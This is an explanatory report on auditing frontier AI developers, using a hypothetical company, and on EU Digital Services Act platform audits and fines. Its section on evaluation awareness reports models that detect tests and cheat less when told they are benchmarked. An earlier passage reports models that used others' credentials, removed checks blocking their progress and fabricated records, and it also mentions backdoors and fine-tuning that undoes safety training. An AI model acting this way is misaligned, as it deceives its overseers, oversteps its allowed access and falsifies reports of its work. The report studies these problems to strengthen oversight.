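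Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor material from outside the model, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

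| What the auditor sees | A claim about Larch it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, through queries | The model gave dangerous answers in these tests | Whether other questions would get worse answers |
| Versions without safeguards | How much the model could help an attacker if the filter failed | How often the filter fails |
| The model's internals | Safety training removed a dangerous ability instead of hiding it | Whether Larch kept its promises |
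| Training records and data | Larch removed the biology papers it said it had removed | What the model learned anyway |
| Safeguards and their error rates | The filter in use is the one Larch tested | What a new kind of attack would do |
| Logs of internal use | Staff used unreleased models within the promised limits | Use that Larch did not log |
| Security controls | A thief would struggle to copy the model | Attacks nobody has tried |
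| Minutes and decision logs | The safety committee had the biology results before it approved the release | Whether the committee took them seriously |
| Staff interviews | Daily practice matches the written procedure | Anything staff are afraid to mention |

An auditor can assess one part of Larch correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. Larch's public model may be well guarded while an internal version with wider permissions is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps when other software directs it. Larch may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed.

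### Why queries alone are weak evidence

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading private models had mostly relied on queries. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too weak for an audit. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Queries also test the model and its filters together, so when a request is refused, an auditor may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter that a criminal could evade blocked the answer.

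White-box access allows stronger attacks because software can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. An auditor can also train the model further to look for abilities that safety training hid but didn't remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

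Some of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query a system but not inspect its internals, is the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that such access produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

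Querying a model is a good way to prove that a failure exists. If an auditor gets a working recipe for a weapon out of Larch's model, the auditor needs no theory of the model's internals. A long run of harmless answers is much weaker evidence that no failure exists, and deeper access helps most in that case. Even deeper access does not settle the question, because the tools for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

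### Secrets, security and time

Developers have real reasons to limit access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several. An evaluator could use a model's word probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and supervising evaluators takes staff time.

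Other industries have dealt with similar risks, and Casper and colleagues group the remedies into three kinds:

- **Technical:** Larch could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** Auditors could work in a secure room at Larch. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities in much the same way.
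- **Legal:** Contracts could forbid disclosure and make auditors liable for leaks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments that already include a secure on-site environment. Technical remedies are less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Casper and colleagues write that developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors, so their own employees may be a bigger risk to their secrets than auditors are.

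These remedies reduce leaks, but they don't stop Larch from withholding embarrassing records by calling them trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose random samples from the logs themselves, that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly, and that auditors count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason.

Auditors also need time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. With a longer period, they risk testing a model that the developer changes before release.

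### Checking Larch's tests or running new ones

An auditor can use this access to check the developer's own tests or to run different ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls these "confirmation" and "robustness". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides confirmation into repeating the developer's tests, reviewing whether they measure the right thing, and checking whether the results justify the developer's conclusion about safety.

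Each task would reveal something different about Larch. An assessor who repeated the biology test would probably get a score close to 58, which would show that Larch had reported the score honestly. A biologist who reviewed the questions would notice that they were out of date, but might miss a scoring error that appears only when someone runs the test. A reviewer of Larch's reasoning might object that a score two points below the threshold is a poor basis for calling the model safe.

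In a robustness check, assessors choose their own methods, such as writing new biology questions or spending two weeks attacking the filter. If their results agree with Larch's, the safety claim is stronger because two different methods support it. If the results disagree, someone who understands both biology and AI testing must work out whether the model is dangerous or the new test is bad, and such experts are scarce.

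To confirm a developer's test results, auditors need the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. To check robustness, they need more hands-on use of the model but fewer of the developer's records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a current example of confirmation, a review of OpenAI's internal tests.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. That would save effort, but the developer's own test usually determines how far away a model appears to be. If Larch's outdated questions had produced a score of 35, Larch could have used that faulty score to argue against an independent test. An auditor should therefore run at least a small independent test before accepting that a model is far from the threshold.

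### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and relies less on the company's own claims. The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, so a high-level audit could establish that Larch's safeguards are poor.

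**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, switches safety filters on and off, reads a small number of internal documents and interviews key staff, but accepts most of what Larch says. The auditor could find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a model that Larch had kept secret. The audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Some outside assessments had reached this level by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

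**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff in several departments. It also repeats some of Larch's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. This could expose a skipped test or selectively chosen results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that Larch is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at this level costs $1 million or more. They recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers, and expected it to become practical by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

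An **AAL-3 (high assurance)** audit lasts for years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, monitor the company continuously and may examine any decision. Records of computing use would reveal a large training run that Larch had not disclosed. Someone other than Larch pays for the audit. A clever enough deception could still succeed, because the auditors depend on their monitoring tools working.

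At **AAL-4, very high assurance,** auditors assume that Larch may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its buildings at short notice, test its hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms control treaties and think that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3, the second-highest level, at least very difficult and AAL-4, the highest, infeasible. They guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. METR's team at Anthropic has some of the broad access that AAL-3 requires, but it cannot see the models' architecture. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the highest levels might cost several million dollars a year and Larch earns $5 million in a little over two hours.

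### How much a clean set of tests proves

The auditor whose 300 attempts on Larch's filter all failed could say only that the true failure rate was probably below 1%. The same calculation works for any number of tests. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

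(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean tests.

Larch might need a rate that low. If its AI agents take 5 million actions a week and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, they cause 50 harmful incidents a week. But if each test costs $20 in computing, 300,000 tests cost $6 million. The results also need marking. Software that wrongly flags one harmless result in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, while a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about three real failures.

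Even this calculation is optimistic, because real tests are not independent samples of how people use a model. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and vary the details. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 10 scenarios with 30 versions each, and all versions of a scenario pass or fail together. The auditor then has only 10 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

A filter might fail on only one request in 100,000, but attackers don't choose requests at random, and one who finds that request can repeat it every day and share it. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries to a black-box system can guarantee how it will behave.

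Auditors can therefore search for failures as well as sample ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial searches, which the company calls audits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), AI agents with a large computing budget carry out these searches and have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

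### When a conclusion expires

A conclusion that Larch's model is safe may no longer be true after the next update, unlike a conclusion about what Larch did last year. Even if Larch keeps the same model, it could make the audited system more dangerous by giving the model a web browser, loosening the filter or sending some users to a cheaper version.

Many small changes to a model can together invalidate an auditor's conclusion, even if each one is unlikely to. If Larch makes 40 changes a year and each has a 2% chance of invalidating the conclusion, there is a 45% chance that it still holds at the end of the year (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a yearly audit, such as the one Illinois will require, is a weak guide to the safety of a model that changes every week.

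Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If one of these conditions changes materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone reviews it. Auditors would study slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to watch for daily changes. Similarly, an aviation company whose operations no longer match its approval must apply to amend the approval.

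AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. An auditor who had to review every adjustment would never finish, but Larch would have a reason to call most changes minor if it made the decision. The auditor could set the triggers in advance, such as a new tool, a looser filter or a rise of three points on the biology test.

### Models that recognise a test

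A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest model would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. A 2025 study had already found that leading models could often tell the difference. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

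Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

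Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding work. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. The models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched the tests to real cases only approximately, but the result suggests that auditors cannot assume that test scores are too flattering.

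Checking whether a model mentioned a test is not enough to establish whether it recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found internal signals in all of them that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signals poorly predicted which responses did. These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Anthropic thinks its own models may also recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

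Suppose Larch's model passes 300 tests but recognises 240 of them as tests. If its good behaviour in those 240 is no evidence of how it behaves in real use, the auditor has only 60 useful results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. The loss of evidence could be more serious than these figures suggest, because the tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the ones that probe the most dangerous behaviour. At some point, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator did this for an Anthropic model because the model so often mentioned being tested. The forum post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating the episode as a footnote.

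Developers are making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some from transcripts of real internal work, but OpenAI warns that newer models may recognise tests that earlier ones did not. White-box access allows another approach. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to awareness of being tested. An auditor could use this method to see whether Larch's model behaves worse when it is less likely to suspect a test.

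Records of real use avoid much of the problem, but they contain private conversations and only the developer has them. Even METR's team at Anthropic may not see customer data. An auditor could start with records of how the developer's own staff use its models.

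## Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The largest online services in the European Union have published three rounds of compulsory audits since 2024. Over the same period, the European Commission has investigated many of these services and fined three companies. The auditors and the Commission both apply the DSA, so anyone can compare the hired auditors' conclusions with the Commission's findings.

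### The yearly cycle

The audit rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated 19 services in 2023 and six more in 2024, and ChatGPT has since joined them. Each service goes through the same steps every year under Article 37 of the DSA and Delegated Regulation 2024/436:

1. The service assesses the systemic risks it creates (Article 34) and takes measures to reduce them (Article 35). A marketplace, for example, has to work out how likely its customers are to come across dangerous or counterfeit goods.
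2. It hires an auditor and hands over data, documents and any benchmarks it uses internally.
3. The auditor examines each duty that applies to the service and gives an opinion on it: positive, positive with comments, or negative.
4. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures.
5. The service has one month to reply. According to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it must either set out how it will carry out the recommendations or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures.
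6. The service publishes the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex.

A service can therefore lawfully reject a recommendation as long as it gives reasons, and nobody has to approve them. The public also sees the results late. The social network X published its second audit in late November 2025, about 15 months after the start of the audited period on 24 August 2024.

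### Why almost every service failed overall

Albert's review for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that three accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. KPMG counted 18 services with an overall negative or qualified opinion; the one exception was Wikipedia. The percentages in KPMG's later benchmark study, *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), work out at 16 negative opinions and two services with no overall opinion, so the figure of 18 seems to include both.

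The opinions on individual duties were much better.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, or positive with comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
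| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible because a negative opinion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose a service has 60 duties and an independent 11% chance of failing each one. Its chance of passing all 60 is about one in 1,000 (0.89⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0009). If the chance of failing each duty falls to 6%, the chance of passing all 60 is still only about one in 40. In practice failures cluster, so more services pass than this calculation suggests, but it explains how negative opinions on single duties could almost halve while the share of services that failed overall barely changed.

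The overall opinion can also mislead because it may not match the opinions on individual duties. In the second round, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with so many duties. Facebook and Instagram were in the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

Most of the failures concerned duties that an auditor can check by counting. In the second round, 43% of services failed Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Other common failures were handling complaints late and omitting figures from transparency reports. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) attributes the negative opinions of the first round mainly to missing computer controls,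 incomplete records, procedures that staff did not follow, and processes that were too new to work reliably.

### How auditors judged systemic risk

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, set out in Articles 34 and 35, are the most important in the DSA and among the hardest to audit. Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that most opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments. Only X received any negative opinions. Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

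The auditors reached these favourable opinions largely by checking procedures. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had matched each risk to a measure, and whether the paperwork had the required form. For example, a marketplace might rate its risk from dangerous toys as "low", record its reasons and name a manager to deal with it. An auditor could confirm all of this without checking whether the toys on sale were safe. If the marketplace also sent its replies to complaints a week late, the same auditor might give it a negative opinion overall despite a positive opinion on systemic risk.

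Platforms must also carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The auditors of Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They avoided deciding what counts as a critical impact, which they would have had to do to say that a particular feature should have been assessed.

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* attributes much of this caution to the audit criteria. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law, supplemented in places by the "management's definition" of a term. Its contract with Meta said that EY would not give legal interpretations. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook interpreted this as at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user in the country concerned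 for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was wrong. When an auditor accepts a platform's definition of a vague term, it checks only whether the platform follows its own interpretation of the law.

The DSA also requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook did not keep users on this feed after they chose it. EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel thinks this is because EY never worked out what the duty required beyond offering the option.

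The auditors have a partial defence, because the duties were new and no court or regulator had established what counts as an adequate risk assessment. If an accounting firm had set its own standard, the Commission could have contradicted it. The Delegated Regulation is also ambiguous. It requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is a question of substance, but most of its detailed provisions concern how the platform carried out its assessment. Holznagel concedes the ambiguity but replies that the DSA itself requires auditors to assess compliance, and that differences between auditors' interpretations would help regulators and courts settle what the law means.

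Publishing the definitions did some good. Before the audits, outsiders did not know that the threshold was seven violations a year, and now they can argue about whether it is sensible.

In the second round, auditors gave fewer positive opinions without comments on these duties than on most others. On the duty to reduce risks, they gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative one, and reached no conclusion on 17%. The comments mostly asked for better documentation.

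### How auditors tested algorithms

A platform's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, is one of the main sources of systemic risk. The auditors had a legal right to examine these systems, and the Delegated Regulation requires them to run tests if they have reasonable doubts after their other checks. Yet EY states in its report on YouTube that it gives no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender, but only to check that they matched what YouTube had told the public about it.

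In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors had tested algorithms. They compared four first-round reports, about 180 pages in all: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They focused on how the auditors had handled platforms' duties to let users change how the recommender works, not to show minors advertisements based on profiling, and not to let advertisers target people by sensitive characteristics such as health or sexual orientation.

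| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked all year |
| No profiled advertisements for minors | EY reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users had stated; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | KPMG gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so nobody examined how TikTok works out ages |
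| No targeting by sensitive data | EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | EY noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | KPMG tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

None of the three checks on targeting would catch an advertiser who reached the same people indirectly, for example by choosing harmless-looking interests that are common among people with a certain illness. The checks on recommendations measured different things, so the opinions don't show whether YouTube gives its users more control than Facebook. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, even though people use the two services differently.

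Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its testing, while EY reached positive conclusions with less substantiated claims. If this pattern is general, auditors are rewarded for not disclosing what they don't know, but four reports by two firms are too few to establish it. The researchers read only the public versions, which leave out confidential annexes that may describe better tests, and they could not check whether the auditors had done what they reported.

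Auditors who rely on a platform's own account of its algorithm may be misled. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, but in one experiment it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors create automated accounts and watch how the platform treats them. To test whether a platform profiles minors, an auditor could set up one group of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with stated ages of 18 to 25, and give both groups the same interests. The accounts would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count how many advertisements matched each account's interests. If the platform showed the under-18 accounts about as many matching advertisements as it showed the adult accounts, it would probably be profiling minors.

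Automated accounts would let auditors test the platform's behaviour over time without relying on its documents. The researchers acknowledge that these accounts don't behave much like people and that other researchers often cannot reproduce the results of such studies. The method also suits only some duties. For example, auditors cannot use it to find out whether a platform's head of compliance is independent.

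### Why auditors decline to judge duties under investigation

In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on systemic risk, the protection of minors, manipulative design and the handling of reports about illegal content. KPMG left six provisions out of its audit of TikTok. Both auditors said this was because the Commission was investigating the platform.

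They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that an auditor needs sufficient evidence to give an opinion. A regulator investigating a platform may hold important evidence against it and keeps that evidence confidential. The auditor therefore cannot know whether its own evidence is sufficient, and should disclaim an opinion. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability, because a favourable opinion could look negligent if the Commission later found a breach.

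Holznagel doubts that the law allows auditors to skip duties that are under investigation. Article 37 requires an audit of compliance and makes no exception for them. He rejects several possible justifications. Confidentiality might justify redacting the published report, but not skipping the work. A platform's refusal to cooperate might excuse an auditor, but EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. A company's right not to incriminate itself is limited and would at most affect fines, and no auditor relied on it.

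The auditors' argument would also rule out an opinion on any other company, since a whistleblower or researcher may always hold damaging evidence. Yet auditors routinely sign opinions without knowing whether such evidence exists. An open investigation makes it more likely, but an auditor could respond by testing the duty more thoroughly, then give an opinion based on the evidence it had and warn that the Commission might know more. Holznagel reads the Delegated Regulation as requiring such tests when an auditor has reasonable doubts, which a formal investigation should raise because it is an outside sign of trouble.

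When auditors decline to assess duties the Commission is already investigating, the public can wait years for an independent opinion on the duties most in doubt. The Commission has stronger powers than any auditor, but its investigations are slow. It took 28 months from opening the AliExpress case to impose a fine, and auditors may stay silent through years of appeals as well. By late 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted this practice.

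*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors in the third round again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG reached no conclusion on how TikTok protects minors, meets its transparency duties or lets users report illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were examining all three. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at Shein, a Chinese online marketplace, including some concerning how Shein explains its recommender system and lets users change it. Deloitte wrote that it had "not been able to obtain all relevant information associated with the proceedings".

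Some disclaimers, in which an auditor gives no opinion, had causes other than investigations. In the first round, nine of the 19 services received more than one disclaimer. Zalando's auditor issued some of its disclaimers because it could not yet test certain duties, including one that depended on an official list the Commission had not published.

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risk. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, still assessed X's compliance with those duties despite the open proceedings.

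FTI's 350-page report was the longest of the first round. FTI gave negative opinions on parts of both Article 34 and Article 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X claimed to have written a separate assessment of the risks from data, but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, since leaving such posts up can also create risk. FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment, so it reached no conclusion on that duty, which other services passed easily.

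X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It gave its reasons, as the DSA requires: the Commission was still investigating, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. This was a fair objection to the recommendations that depended on disputed law, because X might have paid for changes that the Commission later judged wrong or unnecessary. But some findings did not depend on interpretation. X could have provided the missing assessment, or written one, whatever the Commission decided.

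For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the accounting firms' coalition. BDO followed the coalition's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Every opinion in its 86-page report, published by X (2025), was positive or positive with comments, and some of the comments required nothing of X. For example, X's *2025 BDO audit implementation report* (2025) notes that BDO recommended no measures on out-of-court disputes, because X had a process for them that nobody had yet needed to use.

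After FTI issued negative opinions, X could change auditors without fixing the problems, persuading anyone that FTI was wrong or explaining the change. Albert asks whether FTI's findings still inform the Commission's investigation, which is not clear from the published record. He acknowledges that the DSA does not require companies to keep the same auditor, and that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically.

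AliExpress was the only other service to change auditors between the first two rounds. It left KPMG, which had given no opinion on its systemic risks, and by 2026 its auditor was FTI. A change of auditor can therefore lead to more scrutiny as well as less, and the DSA lets platforms choose their auditors.

### What the Commission found

The Commission had issued three fines under the DSA by July 2026. The table compares these fines and the open or settled cases against Meta and TikTok with the auditors' conclusions.

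| Company | What its auditors had said | What the Commission found | The Commission's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | FTI (2024): negative opinions in areas under investigation, including systemic risk. BDO (2025): no conclusion on the duties for which the Commission later fined X | **Final, 5 December 2025, €120 million.** Deceptive "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers | X's answers to questions, outside studies, interviews with experts, and the Commission's own trials of the site |
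| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | **Final, 28 May 2026, €200 million.** Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products | Test purchases, Temu's own risk assessments and answers, customs and product safety data |
| AliExpress | KPMG (2024): no conclusion on systemic risk. FTI (2026, after the fine): safeguards not shown to be effective enough | **Final, 20 July 2026, €550 million.** Failure to assess and reduce the risk from illegal products | The Commission's own tests, AliExpress's risk assessments and answers, information from third parties |
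| Meta, reporting and appeals | EY (2024): no conclusion on several of these duties for Facebook | **Settled, December 2026, no fine.** Binding commitments to simplify reporting and widen appeals | Case file not public |
| Meta, Instagram's design | EY (2024): no conclusion on Instagram's systemic risks | **Preliminary only.** Addictive design | Case file not public |
| TikTok, advertising archive | KPMG (2024): no conclusion | **Settled, 5 December 2025, no fine.** Binding commitments on advertising transparency | Case file not public |
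| TikTok, other duties | KPMG (2024): no conclusion on systemic risk, protection of minors or researchers' access. KPMG (2026): no conclusion on minors, transparency or reporting tools | **Preliminary only** as of 1 December 2026 | Case file not public |

In the three cases that ended in a fine, no published audit opinion cleared the company of the breach the Commission found. For the most part, the auditors had said nothing about these breaches. This protects the auditors' reputations, but it also means that their reports gave readers little warning.

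The Commission does not normally publish its case files. The X decision became public because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it, and *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence in it. X gave paying subscribers a badge that had once meant that Twitter had confirmed the account holder's identity, and its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The Commission's staff tested X's advertisement archive and found that every search took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when there were no results, because the tool made the user's browser check for updates 100 times, two seconds apart. A French research institute found only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen in the archive. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data.

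An auditor could have obtained much of this evidence. Anyone could have timed the archive in a browser, and an auditor has a right to the records of researchers' applications.

The European Commission's case against Temu relied on products that an independent testing organisation bought for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about online retail and had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). BEUC, the European organisation of consumer groups, had filed complaints in May 2024 that helped prompt the investigation, according to Jahangir's *EU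 Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026).

The Commission found that AliExpress had too few moderators for the number of listings and had overestimated how well its detection system worked. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) describes products that stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and traders who put goods in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks. AliExpress measured its success with a single indicator that did not show whether banned products came back in a slightly different form.

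In both marketplace cases, the Commission judged whether the company's risk assessment was right, whereas most auditors in the first round had judged only whether the company had carried one out properly. A positive opinion from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that a platform would pass the test the Commission applied in 2026. The two decisions should make future audits easier, because auditors can now cite them when telling a client that an assessment based on industry averages is not good enough.

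The Commission opened all three investigations before any platform had published a DSA audit, so audits could hardly have prompted them, and these cases do not show that the Commission ignores audits. The published accounts of its evidence mention no audit reports, but the Commission acknowledges that its list for Temu is incomplete, and Temu had not published an audit. Still, investigations usually follow formal questions that the Commission itself sends to companies. By January 2026 it had sent 58 such requests, which led to 15 investigations, according to KPMG's benchmark study. Five of these investigations had produced preliminary findings and three had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments.

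A case continues after a fine. The company must submit a plan to fix the breach, a board of national regulators gives its opinion on the plan, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the board was concerned that some of the measures in X's plan were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. DW (2026) reports that AliExpress plans to appeal against its fine. Temu considers its own fine disproportionate and objects that the decision concerned its first risk assessment, from 2024, and does not reflect its current systems.

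All three fines were below the legal maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission reduced the AliExpress fine partly because the DSA was still new, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). Later offenders may therefore pay more.

### Whether the audits have improved compliance

Albert thinks DSA audits currently add "not very much". He thinks the system is too easy to game and its auditors are too reluctant to reach sharp judgements. He acknowledges that the reports give outsiders a basic view of how platforms try to comply, but worries that even a critical audit like FTI's may lead everyone to measure compliance by paperwork.

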